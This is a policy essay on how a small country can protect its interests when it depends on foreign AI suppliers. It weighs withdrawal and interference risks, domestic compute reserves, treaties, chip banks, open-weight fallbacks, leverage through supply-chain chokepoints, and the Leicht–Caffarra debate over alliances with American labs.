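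*On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) proposes that a government identify which national interest is most at risk and build only the part of AI that protects it. Singapore found that commercial models served English speakers better than speakers of Southeast Asian languages, so it invested in data and training expertise and used data centres abroad to train its own models. Brookings distinguishes dependence, which middle powers can't avoid, from subordination, which they can avoid if they keep enough choice and bargaining power.

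None of these authors claims that international law contains a right to AI sovereignty. In *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, Belli and Bhinder explicitly decline to make that claim and instead base their argument on the existing right of peoples to pursue their own economic, social and cultural development.

Agency is a more useful goal than self-sufficiency for a country of ten million, but it is so vague that a government could call almost any contract an exercise of agency because it chose to sign it. That claim is harder to make when the government is asked how the contract affects particular interests.

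### Ten interests

- Making law is deciding which uses of AI are legal in the country, and on what terms.
- Enforcing law is getting suppliers and users to obey.
- Confidentiality is keeping state secrets and citizens' records from people with no right to see them.
- Continuity is keeping public services running when a supplier stops.
- Defence is protecting the country against armed attack, spying and sabotage, including through computer networks.
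- Independent testing is finding out what a model can do, and where it fails, without relying on its developer's word.
- Language and culture is having AI that works well in the country's languages and doesn't impose a foreign account of its history.
- A share of the gains is enough of the income from AI to pay for the country's own choices.
- A voice is some influence over what developers build next.
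- The ability to change course is being able to replace a model, or stop using AI for a task, at a cost that voters would accept.

### Withdrawal and interference

An outsider defeats an interest by *withdrawal* if it only has to stop supplying something, and by *interference* if it has to do more, such as read the records, alter the answers or threaten a penalty. Pettit's definition of interference is wider and covers some withdrawals, but the narrower one is useful here because governments need different defences against each. A backup model protects a hospital from a cut-off but not from a supplier that reads its patients' scans.

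*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off (the "chokepoint" effect) or watch what passes through (the "panopticon" effect). Farrell and Newman had bank messaging and the internet in mind, but the distinction also applies to hosted models, since every question a customer asks goes to the supplier's machines.

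Withdrawal takes little effort, often breaks no contract and is obvious at once. Interference usually takes more work and may be illegal, but it can go unnoticed for years. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe how a supplier can interfere quietly by building refusals into a model, changing its behaviour in an update, or keeping the evidence of why it refused a request. The paper offers no experiments, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a supplier's limits can constrain even a government with most of the world's compute on its own soil.

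The two kinds of loss are connected because a foreign government can interfere with lawmaking by threatening to withdraw compute. Offers can have a similar effect. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one of the conditions for getting American AI infrastructure.

| Interest | Compute at home? | Training capacity? | How an outsider can defeat it |
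|---|---|---|---|
| Making law | No | No | Interference, mainly threats |
| Enforcing law | No | No | Withdrawal, if the law requires a service; otherwise interference |
| Confidentiality | Yes, for the most sensitive data | No | Interference |
| Continuity | Yes, for services that can't stop | No | Withdrawal |
| Defence | Yes | Disputed | Either |
| Independent testing | A little | No | Withdrawal, for closed models |
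| Language and culture | No | Enough to adapt a model | Interference, or simple neglect |
| A share of the gains | Only for income from running models | Only for developers' profits | Withdrawal, or a higher price |
| A voice | No | Disputed | Withdrawal of the invitation, or ignoring it |
| Ability to change course | Some, or a rival supplier | No | Interference, by making it hard to leave |

### Secrets and hospitals

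A country can encrypt stored tax returns with a key that only it holds. But for a model to check a return, the contents must be readable somewhere inside the machines. Special hardware can hide them from the operator, but the country must then trust the chip's designer. That may be good enough for ordinary records, especially if there are heavy penalties for misuse. For defence plans or a protected witness's address, the safe course is to use a machine run by the state's own staff. A foreign company's data centre within the country would not be safe enough, because the company's own government may be able to demand the data.

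Belli and Bhinder approach the same interest through a 1983 German case about the census, in which the Federal Constitutional Court recognised each person's right to know who collects data about them and for what purpose. Belli and Bhinder extend that right to countries. Knowing who has the data helps a government object, but it can't erase what the holder has already learned. A supplier's withdrawal doesn't damage confidentiality, because the supplier stops receiving new records, although it may keep the old ones.

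The three services differ most in how well they could cope with losing access to the model. The tax office could send its assessments out a month late, and judges could read the files themselves while the backlog grew. A hospital that had reorganised its emergency department around the model might be in trouble the same night, so the case for domestic compute is clear only for hospitals.

The compute needed to run AI public services domestically is affordable. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI public services ran on an organisation's own premises with modest computing power and funding. By the estimate used for Canada's public sector, 800,000 public servants would need about 720 H100s, costing $36 million, or ten times as many if they relied heavily on software agents. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running models for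 government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The government would need the chips as well as the weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips, and the 720 H100s would make eleven such groups.

### Defence and the frontier premium

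How much a cut-off harms a country depends partly on the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the "frontier premium". This gap is small for a tax office and large for cyber defence.

In July 2026, British and American government testers measured part of the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the testers asked models to turn 41 recent flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty tasks. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten attempts. The testers had turned off the closed models'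 system-level safeguards, so paying customers would have got less out of them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a trailing model provides a minimum level of capability for defence but does not match the leading models.

The case for national training capacity is stronger here than anywhere else in the table, because a supplier with other loyalties might withhold its newest models during a serious conflict. But a country of ten million people couldn't afford to train models on the scale needed to keep up.

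Defence suffers more than the other interests when the compute is abroad. The loss is limited, though, because most successful intrusions still exploit old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent fixing those almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent training a model.

### Testing, language and money

Any customer can do some testing. A hospital can give the model a hundred old scans every week, compare its answers with the known diagnoses, and catch an update that has made it worse. Testing for dangerous abilities, or before release, requires deeper access. Nobody can block that access to an open-weight model, but with a closed model the developer has to cooperate. Britain's dispute with Washington in September 2026 showed that the developer's government may also have a say in whether access is given.

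The European Union has tried to make that cooperation mandatory. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. If the US government ordered an American company to refuse that access, the company would have to disobey either the US or the EU.

Singapore's use of foreign data centres shows that protecting a language doesn't require compute at home, though it does require some model training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) warns that a government relying on someone else's model may give up control over how the model handles history and national identity. Anthony quotes the Nigerian communications minister, Bosun Tijani, who says AI shapes "what you think, how you think, and how you operate". In the example, a model that learned law mostly from American texts might draft rulings with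 American ideas in them, and a judge with forty drafts to sign might miss them. This can happen without anyone abroad intending it, simply because a developer collected little text in a language with few speakers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a language costs less than $10 million, so the country could deal with much of the problem itself.

A share of the gains belongs on the list when a people becomes too poor to carry out what it has decided. Otherwise its place there is debatable, since a poorer country can still make its own laws. Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts place most of AI's economic value in running models. A country can gain some of that value through better tax collection and shorter hospital queues, whether the models run abroad or at home. But once its hospitals depend on a model, the supplier can raise the price every year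 and keep much of the saving.

### What makes it hard to change course

Tran's point that a state can have legal authority over a service but no workable alternative to it also applies when the state owns the machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". If the hospitals have laid off the radiologists who could read scans unaided, they depend on AI even if it runs on their own machines.

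A foreign provider can make it harder for a government to leave, for example by storing data in a format that only its own software reads. Brookings notes that much of the dependence grows even when the provider does nothing to encourage it, because governments become reluctant to disrupt services people rely on.

Public bodies can still leave large suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), the European Parliament replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one, and Germany, France and the Netherlands have removed Microsoft from public-sector infrastructure. But a search engine is much easier to replace than a model that courts and hospitals have built their procedures around.

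### Three holders of the compute

The country might get its AI from a foreign company under foreign law, from an international body open to all states, or from a group of states in which it has a small share of the votes. The second table assumes that the body and the group each run models for their members.

| Interest | Foreign company | International body | Group with a small vote |
|---|---|---|---|
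| Making law | Survives, under pressure | Survives outside the treaty's subjects | Survives outside the group's rules |
| Enforcing law | Partly survives | Weak, because of immunity | Weak if the group has immunity |
| Confidentiality | Exposed to the company and its government | Exposed to the staff and the host | Exposed to the host and partners |
| Continuity | Lasts while the company and its government agree | Fairly secure with guaranteed access | Fairly secure if access continues by default |
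| Defence | Lasts while the company and its government agree | Hardly survives | Survives against shared enemies |
| Independent testing | Needs permission or a strong law | Good, if members may inspect | Good, if members may inspect |
| Language and culture | Depends on the size of the market | Depends on the body's mandate | Depends on the budget |
| A share of the gains | Whatever customers gain from use | Set by formula | Set largely by contribution |
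| A voice | Slight | Slight | Real when the vote can change a result |
| Ability to change course | Good, if there are rivals | Poor, if the body has a monopoly | Depends on the exit terms |

Putting an international organisation in charge could make it harder for people to seek redress, because these organisations usually have immunity from national courts. If a company's model misread a scan, the patient could sue the company and might win. If an international organisation ran the model, the patient would probably have to use whatever complaints procedure its treaty provided. A group of states would create the same problem by setting up a treaty organisation, but might avoid it by setting up an ordinary company.

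Defence is the interest that the international body serves least well, because the country's adversaries could be members. They would be very unlikely to let the body help the country against them, and some of the body's staff might be their citizens. A group of allies is much better suited to defence, provided that the threat comes from outside the group.

Leaving a company that has competitors is easier than leaving an international monopoly. But rival companies that answer to the same government are not independent sources of supply in a political crisis.

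Brookings proposes that members of a pooled project get access in return for what they contribute, and that major allocations require a supermajority. If that meant two-thirds of the votes, a country with 2 per cent would need partners with more than 31 per cent to block a decision. It would also receive only a small share of the computing unless it contributed something the others badly needed.

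### Whether law survives if the supplier can leave

Governments routinely regulate AI without holding the compute. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) describes how American states can already restrict who uses AI, what it can do and where people can use it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model, though it prefers to begin with talks.

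A supplier may leave a country instead of complying with its laws. A ban still achieves its purpose when this happens. If the country bans a model that ranks patients by income and the company pulls out, no hospital will rank patients that way. Parliaments ban products knowing that some makers will stop selling. But a law that requires a service may be impossible to enforce after the supplier leaves. If a court orders the company to explain why its model selected a taxpayer for an audit, and the company has taken its records and left no assets in the country, the court has nobody to compel.

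A company can more credibly threaten to leave a small market than a large one. If a country brings in 1 per cent of a company's revenue, a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover equals three years of sales there, and leaving is cheaper than paying. If the EU brings in 20 per cent, the same fine equals less than two months of EU sales. A country of ten million could therefore copy the EU's law word for word and still not deter companies.

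The record so far is fairly reassuring for Europe. According to Figueiredo (2026), a study of 375 language models by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that 11 per cent reached the EU late or not at all, against 7 per cent in Britain. Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no company that delayed or withheld a publicly released model from either market in the first five months of 2026, and it suggests that American security policy may now be the bigger obstacle. But the study ended before the Commission got its new powers, so it can't show how companies will respond to large fines.

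European lawmakers have softened some rules themselves. Euronews (2026) reports that the European Parliament is considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI developers. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, which include some used in courts, until December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators often delay rules that industry finds hard to meet, whether or not the industry is foreign, so these changes don't necessarily prove that dependence weakens laws. Sceptics could read them that way, and Brookings dismisses regulation without independent capability as "dependence management".

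A parliament that drops a rule to keep a model available is still governing freely if it has decided that the model is worth more than the rule, but much less so if it gives way because patients would die within the week. In the example, parliament keeps the power to make law, but it can use that power against this supplier only to the extent that the hospitals can do without it. The country could regulate chatbots for teenagers quite freely if they came from a company the hospitals didn't use.

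### Whether a voice needs a vote

Vashistha (2026) observes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A country that built its own training capacity to gain a say would control its own model but no one else's. It might also gain attention, since developers and governments listen more to people who could compete with them or help them.

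Outsiders influence models without voting on them. Britain's testers found faults that developers could fix before release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which affects how they develop models for everyone. Developing countries in the G77 negotiated together at a UN summit in 2024, and Anthony recommends the same approach to AI. Belli also counts work on technical standards as a form of agency.

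The objection is that a developer can ignore advice. Britain's testers had no right of access, and the G77 can't make a company in California add a language to its training data. A people with this kind of voice can only petition. It may get what it asks for, but someone else decides and doesn't have to give reasons.

A vote doesn't always give a country influence. Luxembourg had one in the early European Community, but it could never change a result. A country has influence when ignoring it has a consequence, such as a fine, a lost contract, a blocked decision or at least a duty to answer in public. The EU has this kind of influence without any vote over training. A country of ten million has almost none over a foreign company by itself, but it can gain some by joining a shared regulator or a buying group whose business matters to the company. Because it will share that influence with other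 members, the arrangement protects common interests, such as reliable medical answers, better than it protects the country's own language.

### Whether goodwill is enough

Under the foreign company, the country keeps its hospital service and some of its defence only because others choose to keep supplying them. One view is that this is good enough, since patients get their scans read either way. Every country relies on its neighbours' restraint, and a supplier's long record of fair dealing is a real reason to expect fair dealing in future. If an interest counted as surviving only when no outsider could destroy it, no small state's interests would ever have survived.

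The view doesn't easily explain what happened to Mythos. Winter-Levy recalls that Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the US government ordered the company to cut off foreigners. Anthropic's goodwill hadn't changed, but the partners' access had also depended on Washington's.

Governments have often refused to rely on another country's goodwill for a service that mattered enough to them. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, while Russia revived its system and China built one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that assurances are never fully credible. Governments also wanted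 prestige and hoped for commercial gain, so these cases don't prove that fear of losing access was enough to justify the expense.

Republican theorists would say that depending on a supplier's goodwill is already domination, but a government still has to decide which interests to protect first. It can compare how quickly losing the compute would do harm with how quickly it could find a replacement. If replacement is quicker, the interest survives a cutoff, and threatening one gives the supplier little leverage. Tax collection survives if another supplier can take over within a few weeks. The courts' work survives as long as judges can still work through a file unaided. The interest in language mostly survives, because a worse model does its damage over years and adapting a new one takes months. Hospital care does not survive, because hospitals need answers the same night and buying and installing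 chips takes much longer. Until they have a working substitute, hospitals depend on the supplier's willingness to continue the service.

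## Guarantees, fallbacks and leverage for states without their own compute

A government whose hospitals depend on a foreign AI supplier can make them less vulnerable to a cutoff without training its own models or winning votes in a joint project. It can seek a guarantee that binds the supplier to continue service, keep a fallback that runs if the supplier stops, or gain leverage by holding something the supplier needs.

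### The "trusted partners" scheme

The G7 tried guarantees first. At Evian in June 2026, days after the US order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, its leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. President Macron expected progress within weeks. He argued that agreeing was in Washington's own interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. The National reports that European leaders lobbied for Europe to count as a trusted partner, and that diplomatic sources described the talks as "delicate and evolving".

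The first list of trusted partners named only organisations in the United States, and after Lutnick lifted the controls there was little pressure to settle terms for foreign governments. Washington also used the name "trusted partners" for a programme that lets companies try the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that outsiders were unsure how the programme worked. If the G7 talks gave Britain any protection, it did not stop US officials from asking developers in September to keep new models from British testers.

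A place on such a list is a weak guarantee, since whoever keeps the list can remove names. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) discusses the arrangement before June, when Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos. The US government then took over the decision. Being on either list gave a country better access than its neighbours, but no greater right to it.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

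Chatham House has also considered bilateral agreements that set terms for access and for suspending it. The right terms would have changed what happened in June, when Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice, according to *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026). They could require the supplier's government to give, say, six months' notice and written reasons, and let an independent panel hear any appeal while the service kept running. In an emergency, the government could block a specific dangerous use at once, but would need the panel's approval to continue the block beyond a few days.

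A contract with the company can't guarantee this, because supply contracts normally excuse a company that stops supplying because its government ordered it to. The promise has to come from the government, and governments seldom give up the right to act on national security. The main world trade agreement lets a member take any action "it considers necessary" for its essential security. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2019 that it could review such claims, but the United States maintains that each member can judge its own claims. Under the American reading, an AI treaty with the same exception would have permitted the June order.

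It might still help, because officials would have to invoke the exception openly and allies would get a hearing. That would discourage a careless cut-off or one caused by a domestic quarrel, but probably not one in a serious conflict.

Escrow would make a guarantee depend less on goodwill. Businesses that rely on a small software company often pay a third party to hold the program's source code and release it if the company stops supporting the product. A neutral agent could likewise keep an encrypted copy of a model's weights in the customer's country and release the key after a wrongful cut-off. The developer would face some risk of theft, and the US government would probably have to approve the arrangement in advance, so a state is more likely to get an older model than the latest one, though an older model could be enough for a hospital.

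### Data embassies

Estonia keeps copies of important state records on servers in Luxembourg, under a 2017 treaty between the two countries. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the premises without Estonia's permission or seize what is on the machines. Estonia borders Russia and had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, so it wanted its registers of land, people and businesses to survive even if it lost control of its territory. People call the site a data embassy, although its legal protection comes from the treaty rather than the usual law on embassies.

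Estonia's arrangement protects records from the host's courts and from a disaster at home. It doesn't protect against a supplier that withdraws a model, because the servers hold data and run no foreign company's AI. A government could extend the idea by placing AI chips in the embassy and having its own staff run an open-weight model on them. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments use data centres there under their own law. Such an arrangement might suit a small country with expensive electricity. But the host could still break the agreement and cut the power, so the country would want a second site elsewhere. The chips would also remain subject to American export rules.

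### A fuel bank for AI

Nuclear energy offers a precedent for assured supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a store of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. Donors paid about $150 million for it, a third of which came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit backed by Warren Buffett. The uranium arrived in 2019. A member state can buy some at the market price if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, it can't get fuel elsewhere, and it is complying with the agency's inspections.

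This is a much better guarantee than a place on Washington's list. The agency fixed the conditions in advance, its director general applies them, and the original suppliers no longer have the fuel, so a supplier that dislikes a customer's politics can't veto a sale. Geography still limits the bank's independence, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and the agency had to negotiate transit through Russia and China.

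The precedent fits chips better than it fits a hosted service. A reactor refuels every year or two, which gives its operator months to apply, whereas an emergency department that loses a hosted service may have only hours. But a state that owns a cluster loses it slowly if the supplier refuses spare parts and replacements, and a bank of chips could provide them. The bank would have to sell its stock and buy newer chips every few years, because chips go out of date much faster than uranium. It could also hold model weights in escrow.

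The political motive for the fuel bank might also apply to compute. Supplier states backed the bank partly because a country with assured fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs. Governments that want to limit dangerous training could similarly offer assured chips and fairly recent models to states that stay below a training threshold.

### Open weights and second suppliers

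The quickest fallback to set up is an open-weight model on local machines, though its developer may not publish a successor. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, gives two reasons Washington might resist a plan to publish models only four months behind the frontier. Any dangerous capability would reach terrorists and hostile states within that time, and trillion-dollar American companies would have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. Open models are already about four months behind, and Leicht expects that gap to grow.

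Buying from several suppliers protects a state only if the suppliers are unlikely to stop service at the same time. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of stopping in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, both will stop in the same year about once in 400 years. If both are under US jurisdiction and one order would stop them both, the chance of losing both in a given year stays close to 5 per cent.

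A truly separate supplier of advanced models is usually Chinese. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as benefiting from both American and Chinese investment but in a "very precarious spot". China also uses its exports to apply pressure. García-Herrero and Dutta note that in 2025 it extended its rare-earth controls to foreign products containing even traces of Chinese material. The two governments are unlikely to cut off the same customer at the same time, and the larger danger is that one of them demands that the customer drop the other's suppliers.

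### Programmable sovereignty

García-Herrero and Dutta propose "programmable sovereignty", a middle course between owning everything and only regulating it. It is meant to address what they call the "N-2 problem", which is that only two of the world's N states can hope to control every layer of AI, and the rest depend on one or both. States would combine rules and standards with a deliberately small amount of hardware, mainly a pool of compute that several of them govern together. The pool would be large enough to take over critical work, test models and keep operating during a disruption.

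They anticipate the objection that a group of dependent states is still dependent, and answer that the pool offers "reversibility, not immunity". A state with a fallback can keep its hospitals open while it negotiates, rather than having to accept whatever terms will restore the service.

García-Herrero and Dutta score seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven means of governing AI, to show what each might contribute to a coalition. The European Union and India score well on governance but poorly on production, and Taiwan does the reverse. They conclude that states outside the top two can respond only by specialising within a coalition, but a country can also set up a modest reserve by itself, as the next calculation shows. Coalitions also have trouble sharing costs. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* identifies collective-action problems in plans for a "third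 stack" built on open models, and finds that states would still want assured access to the frontier.

### How large a reserve has to be

*Programmable Sovereignty* describes what the reserve must do. To calculate how many chips that requires, a state has to determine which services must keep running and how heavily they use AI.

For example, a country of ten million people might have five million emergency visits a year. If the model processes 100,000 tokens per visit, it must handle about 16,000 tokens a second on average, which one server with eight H100s could do in theory. If servers in practice reach a tenth of the theoretical rate and peak load is three times the average, the country needs 30 servers, or 240 H100s. At New Carlisle's price, they would cost about $12 million.

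A more cautious estimate covers 150,000 doctors, nurses, police officers and other emergency staff. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to users, they would need 135 H100s, or 1,350 if they rely heavily on software agents. Adding a second site that can carry the whole load brings the total to 2,700 H100s and the cost to about $135 million. Both estimates depend on guesses about use, but most countries of that size could afford even the higher one.

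Pooling would mostly save on staff and spare sites, since members could back one another up. If ten such countries expected to lose access one at a time, they could also share a single reserve of chips. But the June order hit every foreign country at once, and a pool that could carry all ten through a similar order would need ten times as many chips.

Researchers could use the machines in the meantime, on condition that they give them up within an hour of being asked. Hospitals would have to practise switching to the fallback, and engineers would have to keep replacing the stored model with better ones. Otherwise, staff might find in a crisis that the fallback can't read files from the latest scanners.

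### Holding a link the supplier needs

Chatham House describes specialisation as a way for a middle power to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands already has this position in lithography machines. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that even the leading powers will remain dependent on outside resources, but that the gap between them and middle powers may grow.

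Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes that middle powers use this dependence to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. It says they should stop sending chips to the United States and turn to China if Washington refuses access and Beijing offers it. The threat would get attention, but Washington knows that a country relying on American troops for its defence would find it hard to carry out.

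Withholding supplies also works slowly. A chip factory can keep using the lithography machines it has, although they need regular servicing, so an embargo might take months to hurt American AI companies. A hospital that relies on those companies' AI can be in trouble the same night it loses access. The threat of an embargo can deter a long cut-off, but the country needs a fallback to hold out until the embargo takes effect. Brookings also notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad. Washington can therefore restrict sales to some of the other customers a Dutch or Japanese firm might threaten to supply.

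Most states have no such link, so they would need allies that do. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and bargain for access before they consider an expensive joint model. The plan's weakness is that it depends on solidarity. When the Trump administration put 50 per cent tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, most US allies stayed silent, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Under the plan, a Dutch government would have to risk its own exports to protect a hospital in another country. It might do so for a treaty partner, but Brazil's experience suggests that sympathy alone won't be enough.

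Some countries hope to gain leverage by hosting American data centres. A host can threaten to cut the power if it loses access to the best models. Forethought also expects sites abroad to strengthen AI companies against their own government. But the host has to ask for access in return for hosting. Merchant finds in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* that Australia takes this access for granted and confuses having data centres on its soil with sovereignty.

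### Carnegie's four scenarios

The best remedy depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues build four scenarios from the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap or open ones. Fast progress with a large gap is "Chokepoint World". The table matches the other three names to the remaining combinations, and its last two columns apply this section's remedies to each scenario.

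| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Most useful remedy | Least useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Leverage, with a local reserve for routine services | Open weights for cyber defence |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Guarantees, because the terms stay relevant for years | Open weights for cyber defence |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Open weights that the state keeps updating | Long contracts for one model |
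| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Open weights and several suppliers | Guarantees of frontier access |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, developers stop rivals from training on their models' answers, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and US security agencies push to limit who gets the strongest models. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position in the supply chain may be some middle powers' best option in this scenario. It would help in almost every scenario, but most in those where AI threatens middle powers most. But such a position takes years to build. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone needed them for AI.

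The same lag also leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, an open model four months behind the best model can handle tasks half as long, and one a year behind can handle tasks only an eighth as long.

A country can be in two scenarios at once. At the end of 2026, open models were good enough at handling letters and case files that the gap hardly mattered, but British and American tests showed a large gap in finding and exploiting software flaws. A government that used a single strategy for both would pay too much for its office work or protect its networks too little.

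### Leicht and Caffarra on alliance with American laboratories

Leicht thinks middle powers can't rely on the gap staying small. In *Cut Off*, he argues that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective, and criticises plans that rest on "merely good-enough models". *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises middle powers to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends that they secure their supply with home-grown models below the frontier for basic needs and several separate import deals for the best models. According to 80,000 Hours, he has also described deals in which a country hosts compute and gets access on a par with American customers. He told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that a joint frontier project would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years.

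His more recent essay "Alliance Engine" extends the bargain to manufacturing. American laboratories would supply the models, and European manufacturers the industrial data and expertise. Europe would share in the growth, and the laboratories would come to depend on Europe.

Cristina Caffarra, an economist who wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure, calls this "vassalage with a bow on top" in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. Her *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) argues that a model built into a manufacturer would take in its trade secrets, prices and correspondence. The profits would go to whichever side had better alternatives, and a factory that had reorganised itself around one model would have no alternative. Contracts wouldn't help for long, because circumstances change and the stronger side reopens the terms.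 She thinks Europe has already made this mistake with search engines and app stores, where businesses that built on American platforms expected fair treatment and didn't get it.

A simple bargaining example shows how this could happen. Suppose a factory earns €100 million a year with an American AI model and €70 million with an open one. The American model adds €30 million, and if the factory and the provider split that equally, the factory keeps €85 million. Some years later, the factory has let its alternative lapse and would earn only €20 million without the American model. The American model now adds €80 million, and after an equal split the factory keeps €60 million, less than the €70 million it would have earned by using the open model throughout.

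Leicht replies, according to Caffarra, that each side depends on the other, so neither can exploit the other. This could be true of European industry as a whole, but a laboratory with thousands of customers can lose one factory without much harm. The argument holds only if manufacturers bargain together or keep their alternatives usable. In the example, a factory that spent €5 million a year to keep the open model ready would be €20 million a year better off than one that did not.

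Caffarra is right about the bargaining, but her remedy would take effect too slowly. European data centres would still run on American chips for years, and the open models she points to are largely Chinese. Those models also don't meet the need for frontier cyber defence, the strongest part of Leicht's case. But Leicht has no good answer to what happened in June, when the US government cut off foreign users against Anthropic's wishes. A laboratory's need for European factories would have protected those users only if the laboratory could have changed the government's decision.

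Leicht and Caffarra disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) had already warned of "technological vassalage" in *The AI Divide* before Caffarra's attack. Leicht's import deals and Caffarra's open models both give the customer an alternative. A European government could let its manufacturers use American models on condition that they keep a tested alternative and store their own data. This would meet much of Caffarra's objection while keeping the gains Leicht seeks.

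### Whether the supplier's power is checked

Non-domination requires that the supplier can't interfere at will, or at least can't do so without serious consequences for itself. Pettit describes two ways to achieve this. Under "reciprocal power", the weaker party becomes strong enough to defend itself or retaliate. Under "constitutional provision", an independent authority restrains both sides. Leverage is a form of reciprocal power, and a treaty with an appeal panel is a form of constitutional provision. A fallback lets a state defend itself without threatening the supplier.

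A country of ten million can mostly protect its hospitals from the loss of a foreign AI supplier by itself. If it had two computing sites, open-weight models and trained staff, it could lose the supplier overnight and still have scans read by morning. A cutoff would then raise costs and reduce quality somewhat, which would give the supplier little leverage over parliament. The supplier could still withhold replacement chips, but this would take years to have its full effect, so the country would have time to draw on a chip bank or invoke a treaty. Tax offices and courts need less protection because they can tolerate longer interruptions.

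The mix works because each remedy makes up for what another lacks. An appeal takes months, and a country without a reserve might have to give in before the panel rules. A country with a reserve but no agreement falls further behind while it waits. But most of these remedies don't exist yet. No neutral body holds chips or weights for states that lose their supply, and the allies who lost access in June have no published right to notice or appeal.

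Cyber defence is harder to protect from a cut-off because it depends on the newest model, which a state can't store in advance and a developer won't put in escrow. A state with an indispensable link in the supply chain can make a cut-off damaging to the country that imposes it, and its treaty partners may share some of that protection. A small state with neither such a link nor such partners could keep its hospitals running through a cut-off, but it would still need Washington's permission to use the best tools to defend their networks.
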